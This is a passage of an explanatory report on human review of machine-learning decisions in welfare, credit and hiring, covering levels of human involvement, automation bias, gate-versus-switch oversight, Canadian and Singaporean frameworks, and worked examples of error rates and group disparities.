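# Human review of machine-learning decisions: levels of involvement and their effect on errors and bias

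## Why a person is placed beside a model

In human review of machine-learning decisions, a person checks, completes or changes a model's output on somebody's case. A model here is a program that has learned from past data to give a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Lenders use models on credit applications, hospitals on scans, employers on job applicants and welfare offices on claims. Many of these organisations assign a member of staff, the reviewer, to catch the model's mistakes.

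Reviewers have varying amounts of control over decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must contribute to each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system decides by default, but a person can stop or change the result. Engineers also use "human in the loop" for people who label the data a model learns from. This report covers only people involved while a system is in use, which excludes labellers because they don't handle individual cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor treats the period of use as the stage where oversight can matter most, since a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

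### From a score to a decision

A model often outputs just a number. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are payments to tide new claimants over until their first regular one. The model outputs the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the agency acts. At DWP, a request above the threshold goes to a member of staff, according to the legal magazine Counsel. Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications and set its threshold at 0.56. Applications that scored higher went to an investigator, according to an audit by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

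The use of such models is still growing. In an October written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), DWP said that it uses no model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing another model to select claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

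A hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 claims, of which 500 are ineligible. Its model flags 400 of those 500 and misses the other 100 (false negatives). It also wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 eligible claimants (false positives). The eligible claimants belong to two groups, A and B.

| | Claims | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 500 | 400 | 100 (misses) |
| Eligible, group A | 7,600 | 570 (wrong flags) | 7,030 |
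| Eligible, group B | 1,900 | 380 (wrong flags) | 1,520 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,350 | 8,650 |

The model flags 80% of the ineligible claims and 10% of the eligible ones. Because eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by nineteen to one, 950 of the 1,350 flags, about seven in ten, are wrong. A reviewer who assumes that a flagged claim is probably ineligible has therefore misread the agency's figures.

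Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more wrong flags, and raising it does the reverse. Where to set it is a policy question, because it depends on how much harm each error does. A miss costs the agency money, while a wrong flag harms the claimant, sometimes seriously. Amsterdam's investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. In another Dutch case, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles for childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

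A disparity is a difference between groups in how often people suffer wrong or adverse treatment. At the invented agency, the model wrongly flags 7.5% of eligible claimants in group A and 20% in group B. Group B makes up a fifth of eligible claimants but receives two fifths of the wrong flags.

Whether a model looks biased, and against whom, can depend on the denominator used to calculate its error rate. In a test of Amsterdam's first model, Lighthouse Reports found that among applicants whose claims needed no investigation, the model wrongly flagged 43.88% of non-Dutch people and 25.86% of Dutch people. Among the people it flagged, however, the flag was wrong for 39.60% of the Dutch and 33.33% of the non-Dutch. The model therefore looks biased against non-Dutch people on the first measure and against Dutch people on the second. Where groups differ in how often their claims need investigating,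 narrowing the gap on one of these measures tends to widen it on another. The 7.5% and 20% above are measures of the first kind, which show how likely people who have done nothing wrong are to come under suspicion.

### Where the errors come from

Poor data can cause errors even without machine learning. HMRC, the British tax authority, wrongly stopped child benefit for 23,000 families after relying on data that falsely showed they had emigrated. The National Audit Office found that HMRC had dropped a check against payroll tax records because it lacked experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026). Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors praised the attempt at something new and attributed one of the programme's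 errors to staffing.

A model can also pick up bias from past decisions. Amsterdam trained its model on 3,400 earlier investigations, so any tendency among city staff to suspect one group without cause could have carried over into its scores. The first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few agencies do before they deploy a model. Pulitzer Center reports that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, so the model was not simply copying what they were doing at the time.

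A model can still treat groups differently when the sensitive characteristic is left out. Amsterdam's model used 15 characteristics, none of which was gender or nationality. After a site visit, the IMA (2026), which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in its advances model. Yet DWP's own fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Other facts about a claim can correlate with nationality closely enough to produce this gap.

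Conditions in use can also differ from those in the training data. More than half of Amsterdam's training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city adjusted the weights in the training data until the nationality gap in wrong flags had largely disappeared, and from June to August 2023 it ran the model on every incoming application. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Investigations also increased, although the model was meant to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports thinks there were too many flags because the threshold was set too low, but it has no similarly simple explanation for the reversal. The city shelved the pilot that November.

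Last, some facts never reach the model. For example, a claimant's savings may have jumped because she is holding the money for her mother's funeral, but the data include her bank balance and not the reason it rose.

A reviewer can deal with some of these problems much more easily than others. She can ring the claimant and hear about the funeral, and she can catch a false emigration record if she has a second source to check it against. Biased training data and shifted conditions are harder, because they show up in rates across thousands of claims and she reads one claim at a time. No single file from group B shows that the model wrongly flags 20% of similar claimants.

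### What the person is for

Organisations put people beside models for many reasons besides catching errors, and they often don't say which they have in mind. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how the law handles such arrangements, lists nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to fill. Below is a rough version of that list for the benefits agency.

| Role | What the reviewer does at the agency |
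|---|---|
| Corrective | Clears wrong flags, allows for a claimant's circumstances, offsets bias against group B |
| Resilience | Takes over when the system breaks down, or shuts it off |
| Justificatory | Gives the claimant reasons |
| Dignitary | Treats the claimant as a person and not as a data record |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision, legally or morally |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that the agency has done something about the risks |
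| Friction | Slows the process down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that automation would have removed |
| Interface | Enters the claimant's details and passes on the result |

Five purposes matter most to someone setting up a review: correcting errors, reducing bias, judging the individual case, giving reasons and carrying responsibility. The first three are different jobs within the corrective role. In the study's example of judging the individual case, a program estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. This assumption is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. It takes a physician who knows the patient to see that the estimate doesn't apply, even though the program has made no factual error. The dignitary role rests on a claim about what people are owed, whatever the effect on accuracy.

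The best-known case for using human review to correct errors comes from Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud and began to take their tax refunds and wages, with no person involved. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. Crootof and colleagues report both figures, but they cover different sets of cases, so the difference can't be attributed to review alone.

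Each purpose requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A reviewer who gives reasons must understand how the model reached its output, but doesn't necessarily need to be able to change it. If the organisation only wants somebody to blame, the employee needs no powers at all. The study borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for this last arrangement, because the employee takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

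A reviewer can therefore serve one purpose and fail another. Suppose the agency's reviewer checks all 1,350 flagged claims and clears 400 of the 950 wrong flags, 360 of them in group A and 40 in group B. This reduces wrong flags by more than two fifths but makes the bias worse. The wrong-flag rate is now 2.8% in group A and 17.9% in group B, so eligible claimants in group B are about 6.5 times as likely as those in group A to be wrongly flagged, up from 2.7 times before the review. The reviewer also corrects none of the 100 misses, because she is sent only the flagged claims.

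DWP's advances model shows a milder version of this. The department calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", and the employee who reviews the available information has real power to correct the model, because they can approve or decline the request. However, the employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the referral came from a model. There are good reasons for that design, but it means the employee can explain why DWP declined a request but not why it singled that request out. The review also does not undo the disparity in referrals. DWP found that staff rejected referred requests from non-UK and UK nationals at equivalent rates. Since the model referred non-UK nationals more often, a larger share of them had a legitimate request delayed, though the median delay was only a day. The department saw minimal concern of discrimination and chose to retrain the model to address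 the inconsistency.

### What can go wrong with the person

Everything so far depends on the reviewer weighing the evidence. The EDPS warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, and reviewers can fail in two opposite ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. For example, a reviewer shows this bias when she stops the benefit of a claimant the model flagged, even though payslips in the file prove the claimant is eligible.

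Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. A reviewer shows it when she approves, without investigating, a claim that the model correctly flagged but that she would have looked into if a colleague had flagged it.

Experiments have found automation bias in experienced professionals as well as beginners. The underlying worry is older than machine learning. Its classic statement is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

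People are badly suited to both monitoring an automated system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching for only about half an hour when very little was happening. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when the plant goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

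Bainbridge's other point applies most directly to benefits offices. An organisation installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator can tell which ones are wrong.

It is debatable how far this applies to a caseworker. A claim can wait until the next day, unlike a problem in a reactor, and a caseworker may know things about a claimant that the computer doesn't, which was much less true of the operator and the plant. The model is also wrong about seven in ten of the flagged claims, so reviewing them is unlike watching a dial that rarely moves. Checking the 8,650 unflagged claims for misses is closer to what she had in mind, because a reviewer would find one in about every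 87 files and confirm that the model was right in the rest.

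## Choosing how much the person decides

The invented benefits agency has 1,350 flagged claims and 8,650 unflagged ones, and it can handle the two groups differently. A caseworker could decide every claim while seeing the model's score. At the other extreme, the model could decide every claim within limits that managers set beforehand. The table lists eight arrangements, roughly in order of how much say the person has in each case.

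| Arrangement | What the person sees | What they can change | Errors and disparities they can reach | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides and the model informs | Every case, with the model's score or summary | The whole decision | Wrong flags and misses in any group, though the person adds errors of their own | Highest: a full decision on every case |
| The model filters and the person chooses | Only the cases the model lets through | The choice among those cases | Errors within the shortlist, but not the wrongful exclusion of anyone the model dropped | Depends on the length of the shortlist |
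| The model recommends and the person must approve | Each case with its recommendation | Any recommendation, before it takes effect | Both kinds of error if every case needs approval, only wrong flags if only adverse decisions do | High: a check on every recommendation, and cases wait when staff fall behind |
| The model decides and defers some cases | Only the cases the model hands over | The outcome of those cases | Errors among deferred cases, but none of the model's confident mistakes | Depends on the share deferred |
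| The model decides and a person may veto in time | Decisions about to take effect | Any decision, until the deadline | Whatever the person notices before the deadline | As much as the organisation allows, since unread decisions go through anyway |
| A person reviews samples or logs afterwards | A selection of past decisions, and totals by group | Later decisions, through the threshold, the training data or a halt | Misses and disparities across many cases, too late for most of the people affected | Low: depends on the sample |
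| A person hears appeals | Cases that people contest | Decisions already in force | Wrong flags among those who appeal, and almost no misses | Low for the organisation, high for the person appealing |
| A person only sets limits in advance | Test results and policy, but no live cases | The threshold, or the kinds of case the model may decide | Whole classes of error, if the person foresaw them | Lowest, though the limits need revising |

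Moving down the table, the person has less control over individual cases, but not less ability to address disparities between groups. A caseworker reading single claims can't see the gap between groups A and B, while an analyst reading a year's logs would see it quickly, but too late for the claimants affected. An agency that wants to correct both individual errors and group disparities therefore needs at least two of these arrangements.

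### Ten levels and four stages

The idea that automation comes in degrees is older than machine learning. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter engineers' tendency to think of a system as either automated or not. The list below paraphrases later versions of the scale, including one reproduced by PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers.

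| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task, apart from the machine's physical operation |
| 2 | The person asks the computer for options and picks one |
| 3 | The computer suggests options to the person |
| 4 | The computer suggests options and proposes one of them |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
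| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it |
| 10 | The computer acts alone |

Critics complained that Sheridan and Verplank's scale did not help designers choose a level, though O'Reilly notes that they never intended it to. The scale also describes one action at a time, so it cannot represent sampling, appeals, or a system that decides some cases and defers the rest.

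In 2000 Sheridan returned to the subject with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. At a benefits agency, software might collect bank and payroll records (gathering) and turn them into a score (analysing), while a caseworker chooses whether to stop a payment (deciding) and the payment system carries out her choice (acting).

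A person with full control over the third stage still depends on the first two. HMRC's false emigration records could have misled even a caseworker at level 1 for the decision, so it isn't enough for an organisation to state who makes the final decision.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the ten-level scale obscures a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system acts only after the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless she stops it.

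In their terms, a gate is a human in the loop and a switch is a human on the loop. A practical way to tell them apart is to imagine the reviewer is off sick for a week. Claims pile up if she is a gate, but decisions go out as usual if she is a switch.

When a reviewer looks at a decision and lets it pass, she acts as a gate if the decision needs her approval, even if she gives it routinely. If the decision doesn't need her approval, letting it pass doesn't change the outcome, although she would have stopped a bad decision.

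The answer also depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm lane changes and can override the route, but could never react fast enough to correct emergency braking. She might still set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. Similarly, if a caseworker at the benefits agency must approve every stopped payment, payments on the 1,350 flagged claims can be stopped only with her approval, but she has no part in the other 8,650 if they go straight to payment. "Human in the loop" would then describe 13.5% of the agency's claims.

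Baum and Laux further divide the switch by timing:

- Synchronous: the person can step in before a particular decision takes effect.
- Asynchronous: she reviews logs or audits periodically and changes how the system treats later cases.
- Anticipatory: she sets limits before the system runs, and revises them in the light of how it behaves.

A review is synchronous if it happens before the decisions take effect, however many hours pass. If an agency holds a week's decisions and releases them on Monday after a review, the review is synchronous because the reviewer can still change each result. A review an hour after payments stop is asynchronous.

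Appeals fit this scheme awkwardly because the officer changes an individual decision, as a synchronous reviewer does, but only after it has taken effect. It may be neatest to treat an appeal as a second decision process, in which the officer is a gate. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, British data protection guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), similarly separates human involvement during a decision from human intervention, which a person can request after a solely automated one.

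### One person in two roles

A caseworker who approves a model's recommendations is often also expected to notice when the model goes wrong. Baum and Laux think that one person can hold both roles, but that the roles conflict. Approving recommendations makes her part of a process she has to keep moving, while overseeing it requires her to stand back and ask whether it should be running at all. Working with the model every day makes her usefully familiar with it, but may leave her without the distance she needs to judge it.

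Long use of a system may also change how a reviewer thinks. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system gradually shapes her sense of risk, so even when she overrides an alert, she draws on judgment that the system helped to form. They offer this as an illustration, not an experimental result, but the same could plausibly happen to a caseworker who has read fraud scores for years.

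They suggest two remedies. One is to show the reviewer where her judgements depart from an independent benchmark. The other is to add overseers elsewhere in the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops this second idea into three layers, though Baum and Laux co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, a developer monitors results across many patients and retrains the model if it drifts. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

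The radiologist can belong to both the task and the real-time layer, correcting a report and telling the developers about the pattern of errors. Disparities are mainly a matter for the systemic layer. More overseers are not always better. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

### Does "in the loop" mean anything?

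Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" mostly serves to make a system sound safe. They coined the title by analogy with greenwashing, because the phrase makes the system look good and leaves out what the person does.

Wilson and colleagues start with the machines that Sheridan studied. A remotely controlled vehicle has a real control loop, in which signals flow from its sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to its motors. A person can be part of that loop. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with the everyday sense of keeping a colleague in the loop, which only means keeping her informed, usually on the understanding that she won't need to act. When an organisation says that its manager is "in the loop", listeners may imagine that she helps control the system, but the phrase would be true in the everyday sense even if she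 only received a weekly email about the model's decisions.

Wilson and colleagues also say that a decision system has no loop for a person to be in, because information arrives from many sources and the result doesn't routinely go back to those sources. This seems right for a single claim but less convincing for oversight of the whole system, which Gaube and colleagues explicitly model as a control loop in which overseers watch results, judge the risk, intervene, and then watch what their intervention did. An agency has such a loop if it reads the month's figures and changes its threshold in response, but not if it never looks at the figures.

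The distinction between a gate and a switch answers part of the objection because it replaces a metaphor about position with a factual question, whether the decision would take effect if the person did nothing. The manager with the weekly email is not a gate, and she is a switch only if she can change what the system does.

A reviewer who approves everything can still count as being in the loop. In *Meaningful human involvement*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that most employers were convinced their automated recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. Employers generally said that they required hiring managers to review the scores. Suppose a manager had to confirm each rejection and always did so without reading the application. She would be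 in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, so the employer could accurately describe her that way, but the description would be misleading because she would have no real influence on the decisions.

Baum and Laux accept this. They treat their categories as a description of structure and say that a person who rubber-stamps decisions is not an overseer, because overseeing requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene. A well-prepared person who can step in to stop the system may protect people better than one who must approve every decision but does so perfunctorily. An organisation can therefore use the distinction to state who can stop what, but before claiming that anyone is in control, it needs other evidence, such as how often reviewers override the system and whether they are right to. Wilson and colleagues ask for much the same evidence.

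### Grounds for choosing

Whether a correction can wait depends on how severe and reversible the harm is. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it can't give back the flat the claimant lost in the meantime. Appeals and log reviews may be enough when the harm is mild and reversible, but when it is serious and hard to undo, somebody must also be able to act before the decision takes effect.

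A high volume of decisions favors less human involvement. If a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, having too few reviewers creates a backlog, which puts pressure on them to approve quickly. If decisions take effect unless a reviewer vetoes them in time, a shortage of reviewers is harder to spot, because no backlog forms and decisions go out unread. Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to review them first. A bank that must accept or decline a card payment within a second can only set limits in advance, review the results and hear complaints.

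The organisation also has to consider whether it will find out which decisions were right. A lender learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The benefits agency can investigate a flagged claim, but will rarely learn whether an unflagged one was correct. If the right answers stay hidden, a low count of known errors is no reason to let the model decide more without review. The organisation can uncover some of those answers by checking a random sample of cases, including ones that the model passed.

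Last, the person needs to be able to add something to the decision, as a caseworker can by ringing the claimant for information that the model lacks. If she sees only the fields the model has already used, and her predictions from them are less accurate than the model's, her changes may make the decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but improved it elsewhere. An average over so many tasks can't settle the choice for a particular office, but it does mean that the organisation should have to explain what its reviewers know that the model doesn't.

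### Canada's impact levels

Canada scores systems on several of these grounds. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must assess a system's impact before using it. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the department's answers place the system at one of four levels. The last column of the table summarizes the directive's 2023 wording.

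| Level | Score | Usual effect of a decision | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Nothing directly |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Nothing directly |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | The same as at Level III |

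The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes giving people more to do at every level. At Levels I and II, people would be involved in quality assurance and could override decisions. At Levels III and IV, a person would still make the final decision, and people would also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. In Baum and Laux's terms, the proposal puts a switch at Levels I and II and keeps the gate at Levels III and IV.

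Questions about impact, including its reversibility and duration, account for 52 of the 169 risk points, and questions about data for 55. A system with full marks for impact and none for anything else would score 31% and land at Level II, where a person doesn't have to make the decision. No real system would score like that, but the example shows how much other factors can dilute severe harm in the score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points also takes 15% off its risk score. This would move a system with 90 risk points from Level III to Level II, so a person would no longer have to make the decision. The department must also choose the lowest-scoring option for any question it can't answer, so missing information can lower the score.

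A department can't avoid the directive by having an officer make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes in that scope systems that only estimate the probability of fraud or recommend that an officer approve or deny a benefit.

In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022), a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, the law professor Talia Gillis pointed out that Canada, like other jurisdictions, required a person to make the important decisions but tested the algorithm as though it made them alone. She wanted assessments to cover the person and the model together, since the model's effect depends on how the person uses it. The 2024 proposal partly does this by having departments record overrides and use the findings to correct problems.

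### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's guidance for companies describes three levels of human involvement, according to *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (greentfrapp, 2019), a blog post on the framework's first edition. With a human in the loop, the person keeps full control and the system may make suggestions. With a human over the loop, the person keeps partial control and can adjust parameters. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it. The framework includes a matrix to help companies choose a level based on the severity and probability of harm.

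The 2020 edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), added factors that the two dimensions leave out: the nature of the harm, its reversibility and what is feasible in operation. *Singapore updates its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (Data Protection Report, 2020) explains that the nature of the harm means whether it is physical or intangible. Because feasibility counts, a high volume of decisions can be a reason to do without a human decision, which it is not under Canada's levels.

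Computer Weekly reported that DBS, a Singaporean bank, considered the matrix for its anti-money-laundering model and chose to keep a human over the loop, which let the model make decisions about transactions.

The probability of harm depends on how it is measured. At the benefits agency, 10% of eligible claimants are wrongly flagged, which might count as a low probability, but 70% of flags are wrong, which could not. In group B, 20% of eligible claimants are wrongly flagged, so a company that enters one average in the matrix can miss the people most at risk.

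### The benefits agency's choice

Suppose a flag can lead the agency to stop somebody's benefit. The harm is serious and only partly reversible, and most flags are wrong. A caseworker can ask the claimant for evidence that the model lacks, and a decision can wait a few days. These conditions favor a gate, where the agency stops a benefit only after a caseworker has checked the claim and approved the stop.

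If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the 1,350 flagged claims need 450 hours. Say the agency has only 300. Its staff can check 900 claims, which leaves 450, and if those resemble the rest, about 317 of them belong to eligible people and 133 don't. What happens to them depends on the default:

| Rule for flagged claims | What happens to the 450 unchecked claims |
|---|---|
| A person must approve any stop | Payments continue, including 133 to ineligible claimants |
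| A person must approve any payment | All 450 people wait, including 317 who are eligible |
| The system stops payment unless a person vetoes it | 317 eligible people lose their benefit |

The first two rules both require the caseworker to approve an outcome before it takes effect, but they have opposite effects on the claimant. The agency therefore has to specify which outcome needs approval and what the claimant lives on until then, not just promise that a person approves each decision. The first rule is the best of the three because wrongly stopping a benefit does more harm here than paying one for a few extra weeks.

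The agency would do better to pay the unflagged claims automatically and check a random sample. Checking all 8,650 would take about 2,900 hours and find at most 100 misses, or one for every 29 hours. A sample of 500 would take 167 hours and find about six misses, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate but far too few to compare groups A and B.

Together the two tasks need 617 hours, about twice what the agency has. If it can't hire more staff, it can raise the threshold so that fewer claims reach the queue, and accept more misses. Managers should set this limit openly and in advance instead of letting the size of the backlog determine it.

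None of this narrows the gap in wrong flags between groups A and B, so someone outside the casework team should compare the two groups' rates each month and have the authority to suspend the model. Amsterdam needed that kind of measurement to discover that its model's bias had reversed in live use. The agency also needs an appeals officer for eligible claimants whose benefits caseworkers stop by mistake. Appeals will correct almost none of the 100 misses, because people rarely contest a payment in their favour.

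The choice would change if a flag led only to a letter asking for a recent payslip, with payments continuing until a caseworker had seen the reply. The agency could then send the letters automatically and check a sample of them. But 950 eligible people would still receive a letter, 380 of them in group B.

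## When the model filters and the person chooses

Employers with more applications than they can read often let a model shorten the list. The model scores and ranks the applicants and sends those above a cutoff to a recruiter, who chooses among them. The first cut usually removes most people. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, analysed hiring records from eight American technology companies. An average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the first screening and two received offers. People did that screening, but a model used in their place makes the cut at the same stage.

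People may also help choose the criteria for filtering. At Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, an analyst turns an employer's wishes into filters and keywords, and a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles. The analyst reviews them all and picks a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the service in *Applied and Filtered* and found that nobody records the keywords or the profiles that the search leaves out, so the analyst can't tell who is missing.

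### What the cut removes

In a hypothetical example, an employer has 1,000 applicants in two groups, A and B. One in ten would do the job well. The model shortlists 200 of them.

| | Applicants | Would succeed | On the shortlist | On the shortlist and would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 80 | 160 | 64 |
| Group B | 200 | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 72 |

Even a recruiter who never makes a mistake can find only 72 of the 100 strong applicants, because the other 28 are among the 800 people she doesn't see. An applicant's chance of getting the job is the chance of passing the cut multiplied by the chance that the recruiter then picks them, so a strong applicant's chance is at most 80% in group A and 40% in group B. The recruiter could equalize these chances only by turning down half of the strong applicants she sees from group A, which would help nobody in group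 B.

She also has little reason to suspect that the filter passed the wrong people from group B, because the evidence is among the applicants it rejected. On her shortlist, 36% of people would succeed, compared with 10% of all applicants, so the filter seems to work. It even seems fair, because it passed 20% of each group.

How many qualified candidates a filter removes depends on how it evaluates applications. In a simulation with 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs, *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) compared a filter that matches keywords with one that matches meaning. The keyword filter kept 45% of the qualified candidates, while the meaning-based filter kept 92%.

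Hiding applicants' names may not remove a skew in a model's scores. Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, had two language models score transcripts of 100 interviews with British-based job seekers and 100 with Indian ones, after replacing names and places with placeholders. The Indian transcripts still scored lower on every trait, including how hireable the person seemed. Changing the names in them to suggest a different gender, caste or region made no significant difference. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 and the others were mostly older native speakers of English, so some of the gap may reflect what people said. But an employer that used these scores to screen applicants would reject more of the Indian candidates before a recruiter read their transcripts.

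### Searching beyond the list

A recruiter is better placed if she can go back to the full pool. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an algorithm has first given them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) used this choice to compare the gender balance of the results. Kaya works at Jobindex.

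Kaya and Bogers's data cover 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 of the jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695. They could not see names, photos or gender in the search results. Where a candidate had not stated a gender, the researchers inferred it from the first name. In tests, this method was almost always right when it produced a result.

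They divided the share of women with available CVs whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 is parity, and 0.8 means that recruiters contacted women at four fifths of the rate for men. To see what the algorithm would have done alone, they took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted for that job.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
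|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters, from the algorithm's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters, searching after they had seen the list | 0.876 |
| Recruiters, from the list and the later search combined | 0.854 |
| Recruiters, searching without the list | 0.813 |

When recruiters chose from the list, their selections were more balanced than the list itself. If Jobindex had made the list binding, the result would have been 0.791. The most balanced results came when recruiters saw the list but ignored it and searched for candidates themselves.

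Kaya and Bogers conclude that looking at the recommendations first benefits the search that follows, though they can't explain how. Recruiters may notice what kind of candidate the list lacks and search for it. Or the list may already include the most obvious matches, more of whom are men, leaving recruiters to search among the remaining candidates.

It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from seeing the list. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check it, partly by how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in, so the jobs where they checked it differ from the jobs where they didn't. The algorithm's own top picks scored 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. That gap of about 0.03 existed before recruiters did any work on the jobs. The combined method beat unaided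 search by only 0.041 (the paper's text gives 0.063, which is the lead of the later searches alone), so most of its advantage could come from the mix of jobs. The later searches have a larger lead, but only a trial that assigned the list at random could show how much of it comes from seeing the list.

The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job, so vacancies for electricians will lower it even if recruiters contact every qualified woman. The results by occupation are more informative. Women hold 64% of the CVs in childcare, but recruiters contacted them at only 0.73 times the men's rate. For executive and board posts, the ratio was 1.39. Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired, but candidates were no less likely to reply positively to recruiters where the ratio was higher.

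### When two imperfect judges beat one

Balance is separate from whether the recruiter ends up with the best candidate. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) worked out mathematically when a model that filters and a person who then chooses are more likely to find the best candidate together than either is alone.

In one model, an algorithm and a person each rank the same candidates, and both make errors. The algorithm passes on its top few, and the person picks her favourite among those. Suppose the true order of three candidates, from best to worst, is 1, 2, 3. The algorithm ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the person ranks them 2, 1, 3, so either would pick the wrong candidate if working alone. If the algorithm passes on its top two, it drops candidate 2, the person's mistaken first choice, and she correctly picks 1.

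The opposite also happens, when the algorithm has the right candidate first and the person chooses the other one. Which outcome is more common depends on how the two make errors. Donahue and colleagues mainly assume that a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

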